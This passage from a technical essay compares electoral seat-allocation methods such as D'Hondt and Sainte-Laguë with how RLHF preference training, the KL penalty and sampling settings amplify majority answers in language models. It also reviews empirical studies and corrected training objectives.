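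Switching to an unbiased method would not help, because Sainte-Laguë's and Hamilton's methods produce the same slate. Under Sainte-Laguë, D has no seat up to h = 5, one seat from 6 to 14, and two from 15 to 20. D's shortfalls and surpluses cancel over the cycle, but a developer who always uses five places leaves D without a seat every time.

The errors can also cancel when the shares vary. In 1918 and 1919, George Pólya averaged the results of D'Hondt's method over the possible vote shares of three parties, treating every division of the vote as equally likely. The largest party gains 5/12 of a seat on average, the middle one loses 1/12 and the smallest loses 4/12. Janson shows that for large h the two kinds of average lead to the same theory. An unbiased rule may therefore be fair over many questions on which opinion divides differently, and still leave out the same tenth of the population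 each time someone asks the same question.

### How large must a group be to get one seat?

For a small group, losing 0.3 of a seat may mean getting nothing at all. Janson (2018), in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods*, examines how large a group must be to be sure of a given number of seats, whatever the other voters do. Under D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and Hamilton's method, a group is sure of its first seat if its share is above 1/(h + 1). In the worst case, the group has h rivals of the same size, so h + 1 equal groups compete for h seats and one has to miss out. The threshold is a half for a single reply and a sixth for five statements.

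Fewer rivals can make a seat easier to secure, and the ranked list shows by how much. Suppose a group with share p wins one seat and its m − 1 rivals hold the other h − 1. No rival's next quotient can be larger than p/c, so a rival with s_j seats has a share of at most p(s_j + c)/c. Since all the shares must add up to 1, the smallest share that can win a seat is

c/(h − 1 + mc).

If the group wins nothing, every seat its rivals hold must have a quotient of at least p/c. When there are at least as many seats as rivals, adding up the shares in the same way shows that the largest share that can miss out is

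c/(h − m + 1 + mc).

For a slate of five and four groups, the results are:

| Method | Smallest share that can win a place | Certain of a place above, with four groups | Certain of a place above, with any number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 12.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Sainte-Laguë | 8.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Under D'Hondt, a group with 10 per cent cannot get one of five places, however the other three groups divide the remaining 90 per cent. Under Sainte-Laguë, it gets none in the survey, but it would get the fifth place if the others had 45, 28 and 17 per cent. With ten places, it is guaranteed one under both methods.

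For seats after the first, D'Hondt guarantees a group each seat at a lower share than Sainte-Laguë does. A group is sure of ℓ of the h seats if its share is above ℓ/(h + 1) under D'Hondt, or above (2ℓ − 1)/(h + ℓ) under Sainte-Laguë. To be certain of three seats out of five, it needs more than 50 per cent under D'Hondt and more than 62.5 per cent under Sainte-Laguë. If one group has 60 per cent of the population and three rivals have 13.3 per cent each, Sainte-Laguë gives the large group only two of the five seats and each rival one, while D'Hondt gives the large group four. Janson concludes that no single criterion defines proportionality, because D'Hondt is better by these thresholds and Sainte-Laguë is better on average.

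Some countries change only the divisor for the first seat. Sweden uses Sainte-Laguë's divisors (1, 3, 5, ...), but since 2018 it has replaced the 1 with 1.2. This makes a party's first seat harder to win and leaves the contest for later seats unchanged. The long-run bias is still zero, because as the total number of seats grows, every party wins enough of them that the first divisor stops mattering. A method can therefore be unbiased by Janson's formula and still make it harder for a small group to win any seats at all.

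### The dispute over "unbiased"

The first seats are also central to a long American dispute over whether Webster's method (another name for Sainte-Laguë's) is fairer than Huntington–Hill. Janson shows that as the number of seats grows, the average bias of both methods tends to zero and the probability that they give the same allocation tends to 1, so the long-run formula cannot settle the dispute. The answer depends mainly on how one measures bias for small states, especially those with a single seat.

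In one of their tests, Balinski and Young compare two states with, for instance, two seats and four. They treat all populations that would lead to those numbers as equally likely, and calculate how often the smaller state has more seats per inhabitant. This happens half the time under Webster's method, a little more than half under Huntington–Hill, three quarters of the time under Adams and one quarter under D'Hondt. They judged Webster's method the least biased, based on this theory and on American census data. Other researchers have defined bias differently, and their results favour Huntington–Hill.

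Of the error measures compared earlier, Webster's method minimises a squared error summed over voters, and Huntington–Hill minimises one summed over seats. Neither measure is obviously wrong, so mathematics alone doesn't settle which method should be called unbiased.

The choice of method has visible effects when there are few seats. Averaged over the survey's first twenty seat numbers, Huntington–Hill's bias is about +0.10 for D, +0.08 for C, zero for B and −0.18 for A. All of D's advantage comes from h = 4 and h = 5, where D gets a seat under Huntington–Hill but not under Webster's method. Huntington–Hill gives every group one seat before any group gets a second. This fits American law, because the Constitution guarantees each state at least one seat, but on a slate of four it leaves A with a single statement.

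### When small groups get their seats

Jones and colleagues propose treating bias as a matter of timing. A divisor method with a constant rounding point allocates seats in an order that repeats, every twenty seats in the survey. All such methods give the same allocation at the end of each cycle, but within a cycle, a higher rounding point gives large groups their seats earlier.

They give an example of two parties with 32 and 14 votes. With ten seats, Adams and D'Hondt both give the larger party seven and the smaller one three. The smaller party receives the second, fifth and eighth seats under Adams, and the third, sixth and ninth under D'Hondt. With only eight seats, it would have three under Adams and two under D'Hondt. Some limits on the order hold for every rounding point. For instance, a smaller party never receives two seats between two consecutive seats of a larger one.

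The order in which parties choose can matter even when the totals agree. For the choice of ministries in Northern Ireland, Jones and colleagues calculated how the four largest parties would share the first eight turns after the 2022 election. D'Hondt and Adams both give them three, two, two and one turns. The Ulster Unionists, the smallest of the four, would choose seventh under D'Hondt (if ties go to the larger party) but fourth under Adams.

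Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner (2019), in *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege*, studied another rule that hands out seats one at a time, based on a proposal that the logician Frege probably wrote in 1918. In their version, every party adds its vote share to a running score in each round, and the party with the highest score wins the seat and loses one point. In the survey, this rule gives out the first six seats in the same order as Sainte-Laguë: A, B, A, C, A, D. Harrenstein and colleagues also ran a numerical experiment comparing the votes behind each seat of the largest party with those behind each seat of the smallest. Frege's rule did considerably better than Balinski and Young's earlier "quota method", which is notoriously biased against small parties.

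A ranked list of answers, such as the search results that Dang and Croft filled seat by seat, has the same structure. In a ranking of twenty answers based on the survey's shares, the first of D's two answers comes fourth under Adams and Huntington–Hill, sixth under Sainte-Laguë, and eighth or ninth under D'Hondt, because B and D tie. A reader who stops after five answers sees D's view only under Adams and Huntington–Hill.

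## Does preference training favour majorities in the same way?

D'Hondt's method gives the largest group in the survey an average of 0.6 seats too many, whether there are ten seats or a thousand. RLHF can also favour large groups, but its bias follows a different formula and is usually much larger. That formula follows from the reward model and the KL penalty, which has weight β.

### From comparisons to rewards

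Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts scores into probabilities. If two answers have rewards r_1 and r_2, it predicts that a person prefers the first with probability

e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match people's choices. At the best fit, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' sizes. If 51 per cent prefer the first answer and 49 per cent the second, the gap is log(51/49), or about 0.04. The reward model therefore preserves the split as a very small gap.

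Without a penalty, the step after reward modelling discards the minority preference. The developer looks for the policy with the highest average reward, and that policy always gives the response with the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a 51 to 49 split becomes 100 to 0. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the one in the example is already perfect.

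### What the penalty changes

Developers normally include the penalty. It stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and keeps replies varied, according to a survey of training methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. If π_i is the policy's probability for answer i and ref_i the reference model's, training maximises

Σ π_i·r_i − β Σ π_i·log(π_i/ref_i).

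The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Since r_i equals β·log e^(r_i/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π_i·log(π_i / (ref_i·e^(r_i/β))).

Let Z be the total of ref_i·e^(r_i/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these terms into a probability distribution, and the objective becomes −β times the KL divergence of the policy from that distribution, plus β·log Z. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

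π_i = ref_i·e^(r_i/β) / Z.

Slocum and colleagues insert the rewards that the Bradley–Terry model learns. Up to a constant, the reward of an answer that a share p_i of people prefer is log p_i, and e^(log p_i/β) is p_i^(1/β). The policy is then proportional to

ref_i·p_i^(1/β).

Training thus raises each share to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer and 20 per cent the other, the ratio is 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, it becomes 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, and the trained model gives the two answers with probabilities of 99.9999 and 0.0001 per cent. The same optimum applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

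Both papers attribute the loss of minority answers to the KL penalty, which seems odd because removing the penalty eliminates those answers entirely. Slocum and colleagues explain this by splitting the penalty into two parts. One part rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, and the other pulls it towards the reference model. The first part needs a weight of 1 to reproduce the population's shares, but β sets both weights. A developer who raises β to 1 to protect minorities therefore also ties the policy closely to the reference model. The next section examines corrected objectives, which change this.

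### The survey as training data

With more than two answers, the formula needs a further assumption: that one set of rewards can explain all the choices people make. In the survey on income inequality, this means that 73 per cent of people would choose A over B, because A's supporters are 55 of the 75 per cent who favour one of the two. The supporters of C and D must then divide between A and B in the same ratio. If they do, and the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the optimal policies are:

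| β | Exponent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 39.2% | 23.6% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% |
| No penalty | infinite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the survey's shares. A higher β favours small groups, and a lower β favours A. At β = 0.1, users would see B about once in 25,000 replies and D about once in 25 million.

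Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that much of the disagreement in preference data may be random error, in which case a high exponent removes noise much as a majority vote does. Xiao and colleagues want a policy to match people's preferences only on questions without a single correct answer. They also note that learned rewards are often imperfect, so β may partly correct their scale. If a reward model makes the gaps between answers too small, a β below 1 enlarges them, and the exponent then overstates the distortion. The formula also describes the policy that would maximise the training objective, which a real training run may not reach.

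### The reference model adds a bias of its own

The table assumes a neutral reference model, but real ones are not neutral. Xiao and colleagues treat the reference model's effect as a separate bias, which remains even when β = 1 and the rewards are perfect. In that case, the policy's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the population's odds.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 70 per cent and B, C and D 10 per cent each. With β = 1, the policy gives A 89.5 per cent and D 2.3 per cent. If the reference model instead gives A, B, C and D 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the policy gives them 30.6, 22.2, 25.0 and 22.2 per cent. This bias favours whatever the reference model already tended to write, which may be a minority's view, so it has no fixed relation to group size.

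At β = 0.1, the reference model would have to favour D over A by about 25 million to one before the two became equally likely. Such a ratio seems implausible for a one-letter answer but is quite possible for longer replies, because token probabilities multiply and so a reply's probability tends to fall exponentially with its length. If A's reply is 25 tokens longer than D's and each extra token has a probability of a half, the reference model's ratio is already 33 million to one. Xiao and colleagues found very lopsided ratios between pairs of replies in their reference models, and suspect that length is a cause.

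A view can usually be worded in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those wordings. A reference model that gave every text the same probability would therefore still favour views with more possible wordings.

In the extreme case, the reference model gives an answer zero probability, and no amount of popular support can raise it, because zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority preferences *preference collapse*. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other f-divergences doesn't remove the reference model's bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the training target is still biased.

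### How it compares with D'Hondt

The comparison with seat methods is a deduction from the formulas and does not come from the papers on RLHF. It assumes a neutral reference model, so only the exponent matters.

The power rule satisfies exactness only when β = 1. With twenty outputs, the survey's quotas are 11, 4, 3 and 2, and D'Hondt's method returns them unchanged. The policy for β = 0.5 produces 16.1, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.5 on average, and the policy for β = 0.1 produces A almost every time.

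The power rule's error, as a share of replies, also does not shrink as the number of replies grows. A thousand replies under D'Hondt's method would include 550 for A, but the policy for β = 0.5 would produce about 807 and the one for β = 0.1 all 1,000. D'Hondt's method distorts the result only when it rounds, so its error is limited to a seat or two in this example. The power rule changes the shares themselves before any rounding, so every additional reply repeats the error. Even with the mild exponent at β = 0.95, A's surplus is 1.6 percentage points. D'Hondt's average bias is that large with about 37 outputs and smaller with more.

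A power law can also describe D'Hondt's method, so the two exponents can be compared directly. *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson–D'Hondt Method* (2018) considers two parties in districts with h seats each. When both parties are close to half the vote, the exponent approaches 1 + 1/h, which is 1.1 with ten seats and 1.001 with a thousand. In preference training, the exponent is 1/β regardless of the number of replies.

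The two rules also help different groups. D'Hondt's method favours every group with an above-average share. If four groups have 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent, the second group gains 0.2 of a seat. The power rule with β = 0.1 gives these groups about 79, 21, 0 and 0 per cent, so the second group loses 14 percentage points. A high exponent helps only the largest group, or several if they are almost equally large.

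The power rule is milder than D'Hondt's method in one respect. D'Hondt's method gives D none of the first seven seats, whereas a finite exponent always leaves D some probability, although at β = 0.1 that probability is very small.

### The cube law and squared votes

Preference training more closely resembles elections where each district chooses a single member by simple majority. In two-party contests of this kind, political scientists have long observed a *cube law*, in which the ratio of the parties' seats is roughly the cube of the ratio of their votes. King and Browning (1987), in *Democratic Representation and Partisan Bias in Congressional Elections*, replace the exponent 3 with a parameter ρ. Seats are proportional to votes if ρ is 1, the system is majoritarian if ρ is above 1, and the winner takes every seat if ρ is infinite. For two answers and a neutral reference model, their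 formula is the RLHF formula with ρ = 1/β.

At ρ = 3, a party with 60 per cent of the vote wins 77 per cent of the seats. At β = 0.1, an answer that 60 per cent of people prefer gets 98.3 per cent of the replies. According to *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017), each additional percentage point of votes near an even split adds roughly as many percentage points of seats as the exponent. So at β = 0.1, an increase in an answer's support from 50 to 51 per cent of annotators raises its probability from 50 to about 60 per cent.

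Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization*, use a version for several parties, where each party's seats are proportional to a power of its vote share. An exponent of 3 would give the survey's groups 93, 4.5, 1.9 and 0.6 per cent. In their account, the exponent reflects how voters are distributed across districts. The more alike the districts are, the more the largest party gains, because a party with a small lead in every district wins every seat. Prompts can be treated as districts here. If opinion divides the same way on every prompt, the largest group wins all of them under training without a penalty, and smaller groups win only on prompts where opinion divides differently.

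King and Browning see no general reason to call a majoritarian system less fair than a proportional one, as long as it treats both parties alike. An election also has to produce a government, and a high exponent makes a clear majority more likely. They also find some protection for minorities, because the curve flattens at the ends and removing the last few opposition seats takes many votes. Neither argument applies easily to a language model. A model that answers a thousand people doesn't need to form a government, and it can give different people different replies. The protection also depends on a low exponent. A party with 30 per cent of the vote still wins about 7 per cent of the seats at ρ = 3, but an answer with 30 per cent support gets only 0.02 per cent of replies at β = 0.1.

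King and Browning do condemn partisan bias, a factor in their formula that multiplies one party's odds regardless of that party's size. The reference model's odds occupy the same place in the RLHF formula. By King and Browning's standard, the reference model's bias would be harder to defend than the exponent.

Some people have proposed a power rule deliberately. In December 1967, Frans Grosfeld suggested in a Dutch weekly that parties should receive seats in proportion to the square of their votes. The Netherlands had so many parties that forming a coalition could take months, and squaring would give the largest parties more seats and encourage others to merge. The econometrician Henri Theil analysed the idea in *The Desired Political Entropy* (1969) and extended it to any exponent. Grosfeld's version corresponds to β = 0.5 and would give A 81 per cent of the seats, while an infinite exponent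 would give the largest party all of them.

Theil's derivation of the formula resembles the RLHF derivation. As Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck recall in *Minimally Disproportional Representation* (2008), Theil required the ratio of two parties' seats to depend only on the ratio of their votes, and connected this requirement with entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. Entropy is also the part of the KL penalty that rewards a spread of answers. Theil was also interested in allocating seats in proportion to the square root of votes, which corresponds to β = 2, the first row of the table above, where small groups gain.

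### When one set of rewards cannot fit everyone

All these calculations assume that one set of rewards explains every comparison. If none does, training can fail to pick an answer even when more than half of people rank it first. Kim and colleagues show that RLHF without the penalty always picks the winner under the *Borda rule*, where each person gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it, and the answer with the most points wins.

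If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins. The number of wins is proportional to the Borda score, so maximising the reward selects the answer with the highest Borda score.

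A possible set of full rankings for the survey shows the consequence:

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B, C, D |
| 20% | B, C, D, A |
| 15% | C, B, D, A |
| 10% | D, B, C, A |

The average scores are 1.65 for A, 2.20 for B, 1.50 for C and 0.65 for D. Training without a penalty would therefore always produce B, although 55 per cent of people rank A first. B wins because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 per cent rank A last. Preference training thus favours broad acceptability, which matches the largest group's first choice in only some populations.

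*Nash learning from human feedback* compares pairs of policies instead of giving each answer a single reward. Each policy proposes an answer, and its score is the share of people who prefer that answer to the other policy's. The solution is a policy that no other policy can beat on average. Kim and colleagues identify this solution with *maximal lotteries*, an older voting rule. If one answer beats every other in head-to-head votes, the rule gives that answer a probability of 1. In the rankings above, that answer is A, which wins each contest by 55 to 45.

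Maximal lotteries mix answers when no answer beats all the others. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, while 35 per cent rank them Y, Z, X and 25 per cent Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. The rule gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Y gets less than Z even though more people put it first, so the mixture isn't proportional either.

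Without a KL penalty, a small change in support near a tie between two answers can make both methods switch completely from one to the other. This is because the Borda rule uses only the order of the scores, and maximal lotteries use only the direction of the majority when one answer beats all the rest. The KL penalty makes the switch more gradual, but less so when β is small. As support for an answer falls from 51 to 49 per cent, its probability falls from 60 to 40 per cent at β = 0.1, and from 98 to 2 per cent at β = 0.01.

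A rule that gave each answer exactly its share of first places would avoid the jump. Kim and colleagues show that no method can do this from pairwise comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. If half the people rank three answers X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair is tied and nobody ranks Y first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair is still tied, but a third of the people rank Y first.

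### Temperature and top-p

Sampling settings can change the shares again after training. A temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a one-letter answer, this has the same form as the training formula, and with a neutral reference model the two exponents multiply to give 1/(βT). A policy that matches the survey exactly answers A 81 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, the same share as training with β = 0.5 gives. As T approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100 per cent.

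In theory, a high temperature could undo the training. With β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 would restore the survey's shares for one-letter answers. But it would ruin longer replies, because it makes unsuitable tokens more likely at every step. Slocum and colleagues report that quality falls quickly once the temperature exceeds 1.

Temperature applies to each token in turn, so for longer replies it does not simply raise the whole reply's probability to a power. Suppose a model starts with one token 60 per cent of the time, followed by either of two equally likely endings, and with another token 40 per cent of the time, followed by a single ending. The three complete replies have probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. At T = 0.5 these become 35, 35 and 31, so the reply that was most likely is now the least likely. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole replies would instead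 give 26, 26 and 47. The effect of temperature on a minority view thus depends on both its share and where its wording departs from the majority's.

*Top-p sampling* works more like an electoral threshold. The sampler keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a chosen cutoff, then discards the rest and rescales those it kept. With a cutoff of 0.85 and a policy that matches the survey, A and B total only 75 per cent, so the sampler also keeps C, which brings the total to 90. It discards D, so no replies represent the tenth of the population who chose D, and the shares of A, B and C rise to 61.1, 22.2 and 16.7 per cent.

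Theil drew the same contrast between the two kinds of rule. Squaring the votes shrinks small parties gradually and changes the ratio between any two parties of different size. A threshold removes some parties but leaves the ratios among the others unchanged, so A and B remain at 55 to 20.

The analogy with an electoral threshold is also a deduction, and it is inexact. Germany's 5 per cent threshold is a fixed share of the vote, whereas the share needed under top-p depends on the other groups. A group survives if the groups ahead of it add up to less than the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, a group with 14 per cent disappears when its only rival has 86 per cent, but a group with 10 per cent survives when the others have 45, 28, 11 and 6 per cent. Only a group with more than 15 per cent always survives.

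The cutoff also applies to the policy after training rather than to the population's original shares. At 0.85, it leaves only A and B when β = 0.5, and only A when β = 0.1. In a longer reply, the sampler applies the cutoff at every token, so a minority view disappears if every wording of it needs a token that the sampler has discarded.

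## How large is the effect in real models, and can training remove it?

The power rule predicts that preference training with a typical β nearly eliminates minority answers if it reaches its optimum, but a real training run may stop well short of that. Measurements of finished models show how much of the distortion remains in the answers users see.

### Answers to survey questions

Opinion surveys allow the most direct test, because they record what share of a population gives each answer. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American polls. According to Xiao and colleagues, the models heavily favoured the dominant view, often giving it more than 99 per cent of the probability.

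Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, made a similar comparison using World Values Survey data from 66 countries and regions. They recorded the probabilities that three open models give to the option letters, which determine the models' replies, and also asked each model to write down what percentage of people would choose each option. They then compared the entropy, or spread, of both sets of results with that of people's answers. Entropy averaged 0.77 for people's answers, between 0.17 and 0.51 for the probabilities behind the replies, depending on the model, and between 0.83 and 0.87 for the written percentages. The replies therefore favour one answer far too much, while the written percentages are slightly too even.

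The answers to the income inequality survey have an entropy of 0.84, on a scale where an even split is 1. Squaring the shares lowers this to 0.49, cubing them to 0.22, and raising them to the tenth power, as β = 0.1 implies, to almost zero. If Liu and colleagues' figures use the same scale, the model replies look closer to an exponent of two or three than to ten. This comparison is rough because their figures are averages over many questions.

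The answer a model favours is also not always the majority's. The model's most probable reply matched the option it gave the highest written percentage on only 56 to 68 per cent of questions, and neither was clearly closer to the answer most people gave. Some prompts told the model to respond as a typical member of a group, which may itself encourage the most common answer.

The standard score for agreement with a population can also be too high for flat distributions. The percentages one model wrote matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than opinion in all but one of the other countries, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly divided.

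A model can describe a spread of opinion that its replies don't show, so a developer might try prompting before training. Verbalized Sampling, as *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, asks a model for several plausible replies and their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with a plain request for all the answers and finds little difference. With up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 94.1 per cent with the plain request and 92.2 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. A small Llama model reached 96.5 and 97.8 per cent respectively. Both prompts produce a list of answers, so they help a user who wants several but don't change single replies.

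### Open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot are not multiple-choice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for a motto or a product description. They drew 50 replies to each request from every model and used numerical representations of the replies' meaning to measure how similar they were. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between replies from one model was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models gave the same motto word for word.

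Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is low anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody had measured the similarity of people's answers to the same requests.

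Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the new sample of 750 replies, 80.5 per cent used the river and 13.6 per cent the weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. In replies that Jiang and colleagues supplied, the river's share was 90.2 per cent. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the replies are concentrated, but point out that the rarer images already appear under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt may bring out more of them.

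Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, supplies a human baseline and avoids similarity scores by counting one-word answers. The study put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, usually eight times each. For 20 of the categories, older psychological research records the first answer that American students gave:

| | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, average over 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
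| "Oak" as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Commonest answer, one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers, same 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number is how many equally common answers would give the same spread. Based on the students' shares, "orange" would have had a quota of 116 of the models' 828 answers about fruit, but it appeared three times. D'Hondt's method never leaves a group a whole seat below its quota, so rounding cannot explain a shortfall of this size.

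The two groups followed different procedures. Each student listed as many examples as possible, and only the first counts here. Students from around 2004 are also a narrow sample, although Parikh expects a broader one to give more varied answers and so widen the gap.

The models' most common answer often differs from the students'. In the 14 categories where each model had one vote, the two groups had the same most common answer in only five. When asked for a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. Models can therefore converge on a single answer that differs from the majority's.

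Prompting for variety has limits here too. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, three times as many as with the plain request. But 44 per cent of the answers were "durian", and the three most common fruits made up 84 per cent.

### The majority of which people?

Preference training can only reproduce or exaggerate the opinions of the raters who compare replies, and those opinions may differ from the public's. If 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A but only 55 per cent of the public do, a policy that matches the raters perfectly gives A 15 percentage points too often. Changing the training objective alone would not remove that error.

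Survey researchers correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting the answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how well models match public opinion in Asia, applies the demographic weights that come with each survey. The Bradley–Terry fit described earlier instead counts every comparison equally, although developers could reweight the raters, as a later section explains.

Raters may also share a taste for conventional replies that has little to do with their opinions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues, who devised Verbalized Sampling. Raters tended to prefer the reply to which an untuned model assigned a higher probability, even when both were equally correct. More data would not remove this taste, because a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences would include it.

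Some of the concentration arises before preference training, in which raters compare replies. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the other models' favourite was 23 per cent before any tuning, 54 per cent after supervised training on example answers, 58 per cent after DPO and 57 per cent after reinforcement learning. Part of the jump comes from learning to answer at all, since the untuned model already ranked the favourite first among the leading candidates in 68 per cent of categories. Two smaller models also changed most during the supervised stage. Parikh also cites research that used different measures and attributed the loss of variety to preference training instead.

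Supervised training can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the training examples. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models are more varied than the texts they should imitate, and fine-tuning can bring models with too much or too little variety closer to the target. A corrected form of preference training therefore has to deal with both the exponent 1/β and a reference model that may already favour certain answers.

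### An entropy term with a weight of 1

Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make the policy match the raters exactly. Let the penalty term be any smooth function R of an answer's probability, so that training maximises

Σ π_i·(r_i + R(π_i)).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The quantity r_i + R(π_i) + π_i·R′(π_i) must therefore be the same for every answer. If the policy matches the raters, r_i is log π_i plus a constant, which gives

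R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π leads to

R(π) = −log π + C_1 + C_2/π.

The two constants add a fixed amount to the objective, so they don't affect the best policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. Training must therefore maximise the average reward plus the entropy, weighted by exactly 1. In the survey on income inequality, this *preference-matching* objective gives every answer exactly its share, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns.

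In longer replies, the same independence from the reference model makes the text less fluent. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when each token is predictable from those before it. Low perplexity generally indicates fluent text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model, perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343.56 after training with the entropy term. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 5.48 and 7.15. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the number of possible replies is the cause. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are more than 10^46 possible ten-token replies, nearly all of them meaningless. The reward model may score such text badly, and the entropy term encourages the policy to spread probability over it. The standard penalty prevents this because the reference model rarely produces nonsense.

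Their solution is a conditional version that applies only the entropy term to replies that are likely enough under the reference model, and the standard penalty with a weight of 1 to all others. Among the likely replies, the policy still matches the raters' shares. But a view that rarely appears in the reference model's replies may fall below the threshold, and the reference model's bias then still applies to it.

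Xiao and colleagues tested this version after training reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two replies and compared the model's odds between them with the split the reward model predicts. They measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, with β = 1, the average fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57. On OPT-1.3B, the best result was 0.68, compared with 1.16 under standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B's replies also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

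These divergences are still large. A model that always chose the more popular of two replies would score at most log 2, or 0.69. A model would score 2.23 by always choosing a reply that only 11 per cent of raters prefer, and 1.57 by always choosing one that 21 per cent prefer. On Llama-2-7B, much of the mismatch must therefore come from favouring the less popular reply. This suggests that the reference model, perhaps through its preference for short replies, contributed more to the mismatch than the exaggeration of majorities did. With β = 1, the exponent is 1, so the power rule would not exaggerate majorities at all.

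### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues keep some influence for the reference model but separate it from the entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

Σ π_i·r_i − α·Σ π_i·log π_i + β·Σ π_i·log ref_i.

The second term is the entropy, with weight α, and the third is the pull towards the reference model, with weight β. The third term is minus β times the *cross-entropy*, a measure of how improbable the policy's replies are under the reference model. Preference matching without the conditional part is the case with α = 1 and β = 0:

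| Objective | Weight of entropy | Weight of the reference model | Optimal policy, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | β | β | ref_i·p_i^(1/β) |
| Soft Preference Learning | α | β | ref_i^(β/α)·p_i^(1/α) |
| Preference matching | 1 | 0 | p_i |

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the raters' shares is 1 and the exponent on the reference model is only 0.1. If the reference model gives A 70 per cent and the other three answers 10 per cent each, as in the previous section, the policy gives the four answers 59.8, 17.9, 13.4 and 8.9 per cent. These are close to the survey's shares, whereas standard RLHF with β = 1 gave A 89.5 per cent. The same small exponent reduces the effect of length. If 25 extra tokens make one reply 33 million times less likely than another under the reference model, that ratio falls to about 5.7 under the policy.

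Raising α also works like applying a temperature of α/β to whole replies instead of single tokens, so it keeps replies in the same order of probability, which ordinary temperature does not.

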